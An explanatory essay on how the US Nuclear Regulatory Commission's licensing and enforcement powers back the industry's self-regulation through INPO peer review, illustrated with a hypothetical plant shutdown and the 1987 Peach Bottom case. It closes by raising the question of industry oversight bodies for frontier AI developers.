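# The Reactor Operating License as the Sanction Behind Nuclear Self-Regulation, and Its Absence in Frontier AI

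## Reactor licenses, the federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors

In the United States, a company may run a nuclear power reactor only if it holds a federal operating license for that reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, issues the license, inspects the plant and can punish a company that breaks the rules. The industry also has its own inspectors. In 1979 the electric utilities that own reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced nuclear staff into every American plant, grades its performance and reports the grade to the company's chief executive. People in the industry call this self-regulation, meaning that an industry sets and polices its own safety standards, with or without government backing.

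Nuclear self-regulation has a government sanction behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke the operating license on which a utility's nuclear business depends. A common explanation for the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspector, is that utilities listen to it because they fear the NRC. Some people who have studied or run INPO do not think that fear is the main reason.

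### The license

The license dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which ended the federal government's virtual monopoly on nuclear technology by letting private firms build and own reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the two permissions a firm needed. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed reactor and received a construction permit if the regulator found the analysis acceptable. It received a license to load fuel and start up only after the regulator determined that the finished plant met the safety requirements. The regulator was then the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In Walker and Wellock's account, this dual role gradually damaged its credibility on safety. The NRC took over licensing in 1975 without the duty to promote nuclear power. A company can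 now apply for both permissions in a single combined license, though nearly all of the present fleet was licensed in two steps.

The NRC licenses every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, where 94 reactors were operating in 2024, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). A first license lasts up to 40 years, and owners can extend it by 20 years at a time, according to the NRC's *Subsequent License Renewal*. Almost every American plant already operates under a renewed license, which allows up to 60 years in total, and the NRC now reviews applications to extend that to 80. Owners request many amendments over those decades. The NRC can also suspend, modify or revoke a license against the owner's wishes, on grounds set out in the Atomic Energy Act.

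The order of the two original steps puts the owner in a weak position. By the time a utility needs the operating license, it has already spent the money to build a reactor that can't be moved or used for anything else. It must also pay guards, engineers and lenders whether or not the reactor runs.

Palisades, a single-reactor plant on the Michigan shore of Lake Michigan, shows what it means to own a reactor without permission to operate it. Entergy, the utility that ran the plant, chose to close it in May 2022, although the license ran until March 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades re-enters operational status*. The license then passed to Holtec, which planned to dismantle the plant but later decided to restart it. Holtec had a reactor and willing buyers for the power, but no right to switch the reactor on. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, it had to win the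 NRC's approval to restore the plant's legal operating status, bring the components back to a safe condition, and make whatever repairs or upgrades that status required. Holtec began filing requests in late 2023. The NRC (2025) approved the main ones on July 24, 2025, and the plant regained its operating status the next month. It was still idle on October 29, 2026, when Carmody and Smith (2026), in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, reported that the energy secretary hoped for a restart by the end of November. The approvals had been in place for more than a year by then, so the license explains only part of the idle period. But for the first three years, the owner could not have sold any power from the reactor, however much repair work it did.

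Much shorter shutdowns are expensive too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that bringing a plant back online after even a very simple scram (an emergency shutdown) costs roughly $10 million. INPO has an interest in emphasizing the cost of unreliability, so the figure may be an overestimate.

### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

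On March 28, 1979, the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find out why. The commission wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

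Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility ran its reactors largely independently. Afterwards the owners could see that a bad operator in one state could ruin good operators in all the others, which is the idea behind the title of the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. The industry was in poor shape to absorb another shock. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a set of slides for a Stanford audience by James Ellis, a retired admiral who later headed INPO, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, with billions of dollars lost. Three Mile Island was only partly to blame for the cancellations, since slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also contributed substantially. The factors that Ellis says made INPO possible include the shared crisis, a single strong leader in William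 S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that membership was mandatory.

The other utilities treat INPO membership as mandatory, though no statute requires a reactor owner to join. Every organization licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously, according to the chapter INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the agency published in May 2026. INPO now has 22 members, whose dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million and whose chief executives fill its board. It has about 305 permanent staff, and employees on loan from the utilities bring the total to roughly 375. The inspected companies therefore fund and govern their inspector, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of nuclear safety practice, has asked whether such a body can be impartial. INPO replies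 that its board expects it to be demanding and that it keeps its evaluations independent of the members. It also does not lobby for nuclear power, partly to protect its reputation for independence.

### One evaluation, from the visit to the grade

INPO uses peer review, in which experienced people from the nuclear industry evaluate a company's safety practice. A plant can expect a visit about every two years, alternating between a full review and a lighter one. The full review brings 18 to 25 specialists to the site and follows the format of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that the industry set up after the Chernobyl accident. The lighter review has a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant's recent record is weak.

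Around 2010 a typical full team had about twenty members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks reviewing data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and going over them with INPO's president. A maintenance manager might therefore spend two weeks watching a counterpart at another company work, and return with ideas to use at home.

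On site, the team reviews operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness, along with matters that cut across departments, such as whether staff put safety first when that requires a sacrifice. It also watches operating crews handle simulated emergencies. The team judges the plant against the performance objectives and criteria, a document that INPO writes with the industry's help and that covers 15 areas. In his slides, Ellis calls it an "open book quiz", since every plant knows beforehand what the inspectors will ask. The inspectors also check whether the plant has acted on INPO's event reports. After a problem at one reactor, INPO may send recommendations to all members, and it treats compliance as compulsory for the two most serious classes of report.

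INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, which is the main difference between the two inspectors. The NRC inspects for compliance with federal rules. INPO compares a plant with the best practice it has seen anywhere, so a plant can satisfy every federal rule and still do poorly in an INPO evaluation. If INPO's team finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement". Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that this write-up describes the gap and its causes. INPO then works with the plant to close the gap.

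The evaluation ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person at an exit meeting. It often adds some remarks that are closer to hunches than findings, hoping the company will deal with a problem before it shows up in the data. The written report is confidential. Members may not share it outside the company, but they have authorized INPO to give copies to the mutual insurer that covers their plants. INPO defends the secrecy by arguing that staff will speak frankly only if nobody can use their words against the plant.

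The NRC publishes its assessments of reactors, but outsiders cannot look up a plant's INPO grade. Nuclear News reported that 85 of the 94 reactors were in the NRC's top category in 2024 and the other nine were one step below. INPO's effectiveness is harder to judge, because the evidence consists largely of industry-wide statistics and what insiders choose to disclose.

Insiders have described how INPO delivers its grades at its conference for chief executives, usually held in November. Around 2010, INPO's president would take the heads of the utilities into a private room, without their staffs, and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Roughly 40 percent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the remaining 10 to 15 percent a 3 or a 4; no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated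 only the owners of sites with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

### A private body without legal force

INPO is a private, not-for-profit corporation that cannot fine or close a plant. According to an account of its methods from around 2010, a rating of 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the reactor down, but the decision would still have belonged to the owner or the NRC. When a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board. INPO may also call the utility before INPO's own board. The last step is suspension from membership, which would not in itself stop a reactor.

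If INPO staff find a breach of federal regulations, they first alert the utility so that it can report itself. If it doesn't, INPO makes sure that the NRC hears of it. Under a written agreement, the two organizations share operating data, and NRC employees may watch some evaluations if the plant consents. Their link is closer in training. Federal rules require utilities to train their plant staff properly, and the NRC relies on an accrediting board within INPO's training academy to judge whether they do, subject to yearly NRC oversight. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation.

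The NRC enforces minimum safety standards, and INPO pushes plants to exceed them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans to cut back the NRC's own inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable unless the culture depends on government oversight, in which case the cuts could weaken it.

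### Why do utilities obey?

INPO is a private industry body with no power to fine a plant or close it. It sends outside inspectors into a plant for two weeks, tells the chief executive what is wrong, and announces the plant's grade in front of competitors. Why do the utilities accept this, pay for it and mostly do as INPO asks?

One view is that utilities heed INPO because of the license, since a utility that ignores INPO's criticism may end up facing the NRC, as the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania did in 1987 when the agency ordered its reactors shut. Others point to the industry itself. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* has a chapter on "communal pressure", and Ellis's reasons for INPO's success include engaged chief executives, numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates, but not the power to revoke a license. Sceptics doubt that the threat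 of revocation was ever believable, because permanently closing a reactor does so much damage to customers, workers and investors that a utility could reasonably expect the NRC never to do it.

The newest reactor companies provide a little evidence, though it is hard to interpret. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, nine firms were in a Department of Energy pilot program for advanced reactors, and only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Developers in the pilot can get authorization from the Department and do not need an NRC license for now. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew what oversight the NRC would create for very small commercial reactors. Aalo seems to be waiting for the NRC's rules before deciding whether to join. But these companies also have no commercial plants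 yet, so their peers have no record to grade. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, gave Camacho the simpler explanation that newcomers have not seen what INPO does for efficiency and reliability and take it for red tape.

The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, identifies them by a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The United States does not require these companies to have a license. Because so much of the effort to make their models safe rests on voluntary industry initiatives, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) looks to nuclear power and aviation for lessons. The matter became pressing in 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body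 to oversee frontier AI and the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

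## How the NRC can suspend, change or revoke a license

The NRC's power over a running reactor comes from a few passages of the Atomic Energy Act, most from 1954, and a longer set of regulations on how to use them. The grounds for revoking a license are broad, but the agency usually starts with a much milder step. A company can respond at every stage, though a shutdown order can take effect before the company has had a hearing.

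### The grounds in the Atomic Energy Act

Section 186 of the Act allows the NRC to revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, meaning one important enough to matter to the decision. The NRC can also revoke a license if the company fails to build or operate the plant as the license and its technical specifications require. These specifications are detailed operating limits, such as how many backup pumps must be in working order. Any violation of the Act or of an NRC regulation is also grounds for revocation, and section 186 does not require the violation to be serious.

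The broadest ground for revocation does not require misconduct. The NRC may revoke a license because of conditions that would justify refusing it if the company were applying for the first time, whether it learns of them from a report, an inspection or any other source. Suppose geologists found an active fault under a plant whose owner had honestly described the site as stable and had broken no rule. The NRC could still revoke the license.

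Section 186 covers only revocation. The NRC's authority to suspend a license comes mainly from section 161, which lets it issue orders to protect health or minimize danger to life or property. Section 187 makes the terms of every license subject to change when Congress amends the Act or the NRC issues new rules, so a utility cannot insist on the rules that applied when it first got its license.

The NRC has limited its own power to change licenses. If an order would impose a "backfit", meaning a new requirement for an already approved plant, and the owner does not consent, NRC staff must follow the agency's backfitting rule. They generally have to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring the plant into line with existing rules.

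The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, also gives companies some protection. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it normally has to tell the holder in writing which facts might justify the action. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying, so a utility that makes an honest mistake will usually get time to fix it. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

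Congress also considered what would happen to the fuel and the electricity. After revoking a license, the NRC may immediately take back the enriched uranium or plutonium at the plant. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, it may also enter the plant and run it. Section 188, which reads the same in the U.S. Code print of March 2026, lets the NRC order a plant that has lost its license to keep operating if "public convenience and necessity" requires it. The NRC must first consult the appropriate state or federal regulator, and the owner receives compensation. Revoking a bad operator's license therefore need not cut off the power, although taking over a reactor would be a drastic step.

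### Adequate protection and reasonable assurance

Adequate protection is the level of public safety that the Act requires of a nuclear plant. Congress did not define the term or set a numerical limit, and it does not mean zero risk. Reasonable assurance is the degree of confidence the NRC must have that a plant meets this standard, and it does not require certainty. Before issuing a combined license, for example, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the company will build and run the plant in line with the license, the Act and the regulations.

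In practice, the NRC's rules mostly define what counts as adequate protection. In a February notice revising its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2026) wrote that compliance with its regulations presumptively assures adequate protection, so it treats a plant that follows the rules as safe enough unless someone shows otherwise.

This presumption limits how far the NRC's power over licenses can support INPO's higher standards. The NRC may have no grounds to act against the license of a plant whose only failing is a poor INPO grade. Fear of losing the license could still motivate the owner, but only if the owner thinks the weaknesses INPO found will eventually become violations or hazards.

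### Milder measures

The NRC handles most violations with measures much milder than an order. According to its Enforcement Manual, staff normally treat the least serious ones as "noncited violations". They briefly record the problem and the company's remedy in an inspection report and issue no formal citation. Staff rate the significance of each inspection finding at a reactor by color, from green (lowest) through white and yellow to red (highest). *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a violation rated white or worse leads to a notice of violation and sometimes to a fine. The NRC took 71 such "escalated" actions in 2025, of which 23 concerned operating reactors and most of the rest concerned users of nuclear materials.

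A notice of violation states which rule the company allegedly broke and how. The NRC can require the company to reply in writing, usually within 20 days, explaining what it has done, what it will do next and when it will fully comply. If the reply is inadequate, the NRC may issue a demand for information, which the company must answer under oath. The NRC uses the answer to decide whether to issue an order.

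A civil penalty is a fine imposed without a criminal case. The maximum is $372,240 per violation, according to *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 30-day violation could cost up to about $11.2 million. That is close to the cost Jeff Place of INPO estimated for a single simple emergency shutdown. Losing a few weeks' operation can matter more to a reactor's owner than the fine.

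The NRC can also settle matters by agreement. In a confirmatory action letter, it records steps a company has promised to take, such as keeping a reactor shut until it has replaced a pump. The letter does not bind the company as an order does, but a company that breaks its promise can expect an order. A company may instead consent to a binding order, giving up its right to a hearing and to challenge the order in court. Some agreements come out of mediation. In its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), the NRC made clear that it agrees to mediate partly to get more comprehensive corrective action than it would expect from ordinary enforcement.

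An order to modify, suspend or revoke the license is the most severe measure. The staff do not have to try milder measures first, and they can omit the separate notice of violation if an order already identifies the apparent violation.

### How an order takes effect

The NRC's procedure for orders is in 10 CFR 2.202. The NRC begins by serving the company with an order that states the alleged violations, or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that it considers sufficient grounds for action. The order must also specify the proposed action, the issues for a hearing and the date it takes effect. The company normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and to demand a hearing. Other people whom the order may harm can also request one.

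A company can ordinarily contest an order before it takes effect, as the NRC (2015) explained when it revised this procedure. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful, and states its reasons. The reason can be something other than a reactor accident or the company's own conduct. In one such order, the NRC required holders of certain quantities of radioactive material to adopt new security measures because of the "current threat environment".

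A company can ask the presiding officer, who acts as the judge in an NRC hearing, to lift an order's immediate effect. It must present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to respond, and must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for it to take effect immediately.

The order stays in force during this dispute because the presiding officer has no power to put it on hold. Even if the company wins, the decision has no effect until the NRC's commissioners act on it. The NRC is supposed to hold a full hearing soon afterward but can postpone it for good cause. A company with a strong case could therefore still lose weeks or months of revenue from an idle reactor.

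### Requests from outsiders

Under section 2.206 of the regulations, anyone can ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a license. The petitioner, who might be a neighbor of the plant, a state official or an advocacy group, must name the action they want and give the facts behind it. Within a "reasonable time", the director of the relevant NRC office must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not.

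A petitioner who gets a refusal has little recourse. The commissioners may review the director's decision on their own initiative within 25 days, but they do not accept requests for review. Federal appeals courts have generally declined to review these refusals.

Outsiders have a stronger right once the NRC has begun a proceeding. Section 189 of the Act entitles any person whose interest the proceeding may affect to a hearing. But the NRC can limit the hearing to whether its order should stand. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to grant a hearing to the Massachusetts attorney general, who wanted stricter measures at the Pilgrim plant than the NRC had ordered. Neighbors who want a stricter order may therefore be unable to argue for one at a hearing, although a utility can use a hearing to argue that the order is too strict.

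### A hypothetical shutdown

At a hypothetical single-reactor plant called Lakeside, an NRC inspector discovers in March that one of the backup diesel generators could not have started at any time in the past six weeks. The generator powers cooling pumps if the plant loses its outside electricity. Lakeside's technical specifications allow the reactor to run without the generator for only a few days, so the utility has unknowingly been violating its license. Mechanics repair the generator that afternoon. The NRC rates the finding white and sends a notice of violation. The utility replies that a mechanic misread a test procedure, that it has retrained the crew, and that it will recheck all similar tests by June.

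(If the inspector had found the fault on the first day and the mechanics had been unable to fix it, the operators would have had to shut the reactor down themselves when the allowed time ran out. A license can stop a reactor this way without any order from the NRC.)

In July inspectors find two cooling pumps that nobody has tested since the winter, and the NRC proposes a fine. The utility promises to shut down in September for a complete round of tests, and the NRC records the promise in a confirmatory action letter. In August a technician tells the NRC that supervisors have been signing off on tests that nobody performed. Investigators compare the signatures with the plant's door records and confirm dozens of cases.

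Neither the utility nor the NRC now knows which of Lakeside's pumps, valves and generators would work in an emergency, though nothing has leaked or exploded. The NRC could probably justify an immediately effective order, either because the supervisors acted willfully or because public safety requires it. The NRC suspends the utility's authority to run the reactor, and the operators shut it down.

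The utility could contest the order, but the reactor would earn nothing in the meantime and the evidence of false signatures is strong, so the utility consents. The NRC has written conditions for restart into this particular order. The utility must test every safety system on an agreed list with independent witnesses present, remove the supervisors who signed false records, and submit a plan to prevent a repeat. It may restart the reactor only after a named NRC official agrees in writing that it has met these conditions. NRC inspectors watch some of the tests, repeat others and interview the staff. In November they find that one valve still sticks, and the utility spends three more weeks replacing it. The official then lifts the suspension, and the reactor returns to full power in stages, each of which the NRC checks.

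If the utility had failed to meet the conditions, the NRC could have kept the reactor shut down by leaving the suspension in place, without revoking the license. Revocation would matter more if the NRC concluded that this owner should never run the plant again.

### Why the NRC need not wait for an accident

The NRC must decide whether it still has reasonable assurance that Lakeside can operate safely in the future. An accident would be one reason to conclude that it does not, but missing or false information can be enough. The Act was designed to prevent accidents, and a regulator that had to wait for one before acting could not prevent the most dangerous failures. In 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had occurred.

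Under the NRC's general hearing rules, the burden of proof usually falls on the party making the request, such as an applicant seeking a license or NRC staff seeking an order. If Lakeside's owner had contested the suspension, the staff would have had to justify it. Once the suspension stands and makes restart conditional, the owner is asking for permission, much as it was before the reactor first started up.

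The NRC has written the same arrangement into a rule on emergency planning. If it finds that a plant's emergency plans do not give reasonable assurance that people could protect themselves, and the owner does not correct them within four months, the NRC decides whether the plant must shut down. Under *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses* (eCFR, 2026), the NRC considers whether the owner can demonstrate "to the Commission's satisfaction" that the faults are minor, that temporary measures are enough, or that there are other compelling reasons to keep running. This rule applies to reactors licensed under Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, and closely follows an older rule for existing plants.

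The NRC treats individuals in a similar way. The NRC's *In the Matter of James Chaisson* concerns a man who failed to carry out steps he had agreed to in an earlier order. The agency barred him from NRC-licensed work for at least three years, and after that until he could provide reasonable assurance that he would use radioactive materials safely.

The owner has to prove that it is ready partly because it has the equipment, records and staff to find out what is wrong far more easily than a visiting inspector can. If the NRC instead had to prove that a suspended plant was still unsafe, the owner could benefit from being slow or uncooperative. With the burden on the owner, poor answers prolong the shutdown and the loss of revenue. The drawback is that NRC officials get a lot of discretion, and an owner who thinks their demands are excessive may find it cheaper to meet them than to argue.

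### Changes in 2026

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook, but by the fall of 2026 it had left these powers largely intact. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, gave the agency 18 months to finish revising its regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. As of July 2026, Section 2.202 had last been amended in March, according to the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* (2026). It now refers to Part 53, but the grounds for an order and the 20-day deadline remain.

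The NRC has also finalized a rule to speed up hearings on license applications, with a target of about a year for most cases and about six months for the simplest, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). When the agency proposed the rule in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), it expected only minimal effects on enforcement cases.

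A bigger change may come from revisions to the safety rules that these powers enforce. In July the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing and safety oversight, which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (gHale, 2026). The agency has separately proposed to stop requiring companies to minimize radiation that is already below federal limits, a change it says would maintain reasonable assurance of adequate protection (Washington Examiner, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation*). If the NRC drops a requirement, a company that stops meeting it commits no violation, and the presumption of adequate protection works in the company's favor. The NRC could therefore have fewer grounds for shutting a reactor, even if it kept its full power to do so.

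## The view that the license gave peer review its force

On this view, a utility heeds INPO because it fears the NRC. The weaknesses that INPO finds, such as lax supervision, tend to lead to broken rules and near misses, which can give the NRC grounds to shut down the reactor and cut off its income. A bad INPO grade is an early, private warning of trouble that may later become public and far more expensive, so a sensible executive will fix the problems before the NRC steps in.

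The threat can work even if a shutdown is unlikely. If a long shutdown would cost the owner $250 million, even a 2 percent chance of one would justify spending up to $5 million on prevention, four times the largest fine the NRC had imposed by 1989. An ignored warning can also hurt the owner later, because managers can hardly claim to the NRC that they didn't know about a problem when INPO has told them about it several years running.

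The main evidence for this view comes from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO normally keeps its evaluations secret, but much of its correspondence about Peach Bottom is public because the company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

### INPO's warnings

In December 1984, INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time. Its team told Austin and the chief executive, Lee Everett, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work, partly because they expected headquarters to overrule them. INPO was worried enough to schedule its next visit early.

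That visit, in December 1985, went worse. On January 3, 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards of performance at the plant were "unacceptably low". Among other things, his inspectors had seen operators reading unauthorized material on duty. At the exit meeting four days later, INPO put Peach Bottom in the lowest of its five categories, which it called "marginal". INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom and had put only three others in that category.

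Everett's managers had studied INPO's findings before the meeting and came ready to argue. They successfully challenged four or five of the findings, which then took up much of the discussion. Pate wrote to Everett again on January 13. His team had recorded 431 deficiencies, 141 of them involving staff performance. Even if INPO dropped a fifth of them, he pointed out, Peach Bottom would still have far more than most plants. He accused the company of using its expertise to defend the status quo, and predicted that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need".

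Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting. He wrote that the company had raised its objections to help INPO improve its inspections. But he accepted that Peach Bottom's management needed significant improvement, and promised not to rest until INPO rated the plant among the best.

A small INPO team went back in April to check on progress and saw some improvement. It also saw a shift technical adviser, an engineer who helps the crew think through problems, come up behind the operator of a running reactor and kick him behind the knee, buckling his legs. On another occasion the adviser threw a pad of paper at an operator. Neither supervisor in charge told the adviser to stop.

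Operators at the plant had meanwhile made a more serious mistake. In March 1986, while starting up Unit 3, they withdrew control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, in the wrong order. In 1983, Pate had written to INPO's members about this kind of error. Peach Bottom's training coordinator had put INPO's follow-up report on the operators' required reading list, but another engineer had taken it off. INPO's own reviewer did not think that poor training was a major cause of the mistake. Still, the report's removal suggests that some people at the plant took INPO's advice lightly.

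By the fall of 1986 INPO had moved Peach Bottom up one category, to a 4. INPO listed 23 repeated or carried-over findings, compared with 25 the year before and 26 the year before that.

### Six fines and a shutdown order

The NRC had not done much better. *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987) lists the six fines that the NRC imposed or proposed between March 1983 and February 1987. They ranged from $25,000, for poor radiation protection, to $200,000, for the control rod mistake, and totaled $485,000. LegiStorm's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* reports that Congress's auditors arrived at the same total. In June 1984 the NRC also issued an order modifying the plant's license to require the company to review its operating procedures. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep. The NRC called the company in for a meeting and asked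 how it would prevent a recurrence, but took no enforcement action.

The NRC also tried private persuasion. In June 1986 its most senior staff official wrote to Everett to express personal concern about the plant. In November the NRC's chair met Everett privately in Atlanta, where INPO has its headquarters.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric, which had designed the reactors, and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. In Pate's account, the operators resented these outsiders and probably behaved worse because of them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC.

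The NRC's regional office received the information on March 24, 1987. Two days later an allegation of sleeping reached the company's vice president for nuclear operations, who ordered that anyone who appeared to be asleep in the control room be suspended immediately. By then the NRC was sending its own people to watch, and in *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*, Cowgill (1987) set out a schedule that would generally keep an inspector in the control room at all hours from March 27.

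On March 31, a week after the engineers' information reached the NRC, the agency suspended power operations at Peach Bottom. The company had to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and keep Unit 2, which was already down for refueling, offline. In a notice to every other American reactor owner, the NRC said its inspectors had found that control room staff had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift (NRC, 1987). Shift supervisors and more senior plant managers had either known and condoned this or should have known.

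The order changed Everett's tone. According to a plant manager's memo filed with Gallo's list, Everett told staff on April 3 that the company was treating the shutdown as seriously as a nuclear accident and that he knew his own job was at risk. He also asked INPO for help, and Pate assembled a panel of four executives from other utilities and one INPO official to advise on the recovery.

The behavior was worse than the company had told INPO. In May the company reported that essentially all its control room operators had been accused of sleeping or inattention in the months before the shutdown. When INPO asked in December to read the interviews from the company's internal investigation, the company at first refused. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and an INPO manager eventually read about seven inches of documents. Witnesses described a time when everyone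 in the control room was asleep. They also described video games, rubber band fights, and a crew that threw out a quality inspector and laughed about it afterwards.

### A plan that blamed the plant

The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August 1987. In it, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of new operators, and a culture that dated from before the Three Mile Island accident, and said headquarters had merely been slow to notice these problems. The company had replaced the plant manager and was replacing the head of every shift, but it had made no evident changes at headquarters. Its executives pointed to Limerick, their other nuclear plant, as proof that they could run a reactor well.

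Pate told a committee of the company's board on August 28 that this diagnosis was wrong. He argued that operating crews were much the same everywhere, so bad behavior by a whole crew reflected the climate that management had set. He said the plan contained useful steps and might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but any changes were "not likely to be sustained" because headquarters had not changed. A plan that sent operators but not their managers for psychological assessment would also convince the operators that they were scapegoats.

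The NRC was reaching a similar conclusion. On September 11 a senior NRC official telephoned a member of INPO's panel, worried that the company was trying to blame everything on its operators. The panel member passed this on to the company. The transcript in NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987) shows that three days later Everett and his colleagues still gave the NRC's commissioners much the same explanation. Everett called the shutdown "the most devastating event in my career with the company", but Austin maintained that the deficiencies were specific to Peach Bottom.

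The NRC's chair, Lando Zech, rejected this. He told Everett that corporate management was at least as serious a problem as the operators, and that he was far from ready to authorize a restart. In October the NRC suspended its review of the plan because the company had not addressed its inability to find and fix its own problems.

INPO had evaluated the plant again in September and returned it to the lowest category. The company announced a reorganization on October 9. When INPO presented more criticism in late October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. Pate found this one of the most disturbing moments of the visits. Seven months of shutdown had led the company to reorganize, but apparently had not convinced its chief executive that he was part of the problem.

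### Pate's letter and the changes at the top

On January 11, 1988, Pate wrote a 12-page letter to Robert Harrison, who chaired the board's special committee. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but directed most of his criticism at headquarters. He wrote that its executives had received more than ample warning, and that the company had punished operators, supervisors and the plant manager but apparently nobody at headquarters. He added that most of the managers who had failed for years held key positions in the new organization, and that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear business would not be enough.

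Pate also asked the company to share the letter and its attachments with the NRC's leaders, the plant's co-owners and the insurer, and he sent copies for every member of the board.

Austin replied for the company in a letter to the NRC on January 29. He thought that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues", which was fair, since INPO had been making many of the same points since 1984. But he also wrote that he, Everett and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate response. He listed 29 people the company had hired from outside for its new nuclear organization, and promised that it would also look outside for someone to lead the organization.

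Two weeks later the company published the rest of its revised plan. Everett told employees in an open letter at the front of Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* that changes in a company's culture "must start at the very top". He and Austin both retired in March, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Joseph Paquette replaced them, and Corbin McNeill took charge of the nuclear business. In April the company revised its plan again. The NRC wrote that this revision responded to the new leadership and to some of INPO's recommendations.

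### The restart

The final plan gave the nuclear business its own chain of command. Previously, the plant had shared engineering and maintenance departments with the company's other power stations. A vice president now worked at the site and was in charge there. The company increased the number of management positions at the plant from 23 to 54 and added a manager to every shift. According to notes filed with Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, about half of the new managers came from outside the company.

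In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, and it fined most of the operators individually. It had also considered revoking the operators' own licenses, which are separate from the plant's, but decided not to, partly because the operators had admitted their behavior and been retrained, and partly because management bore much of the blame. The NRC approved the company's plan in October, then sent inspectors to check whether the company was following it.

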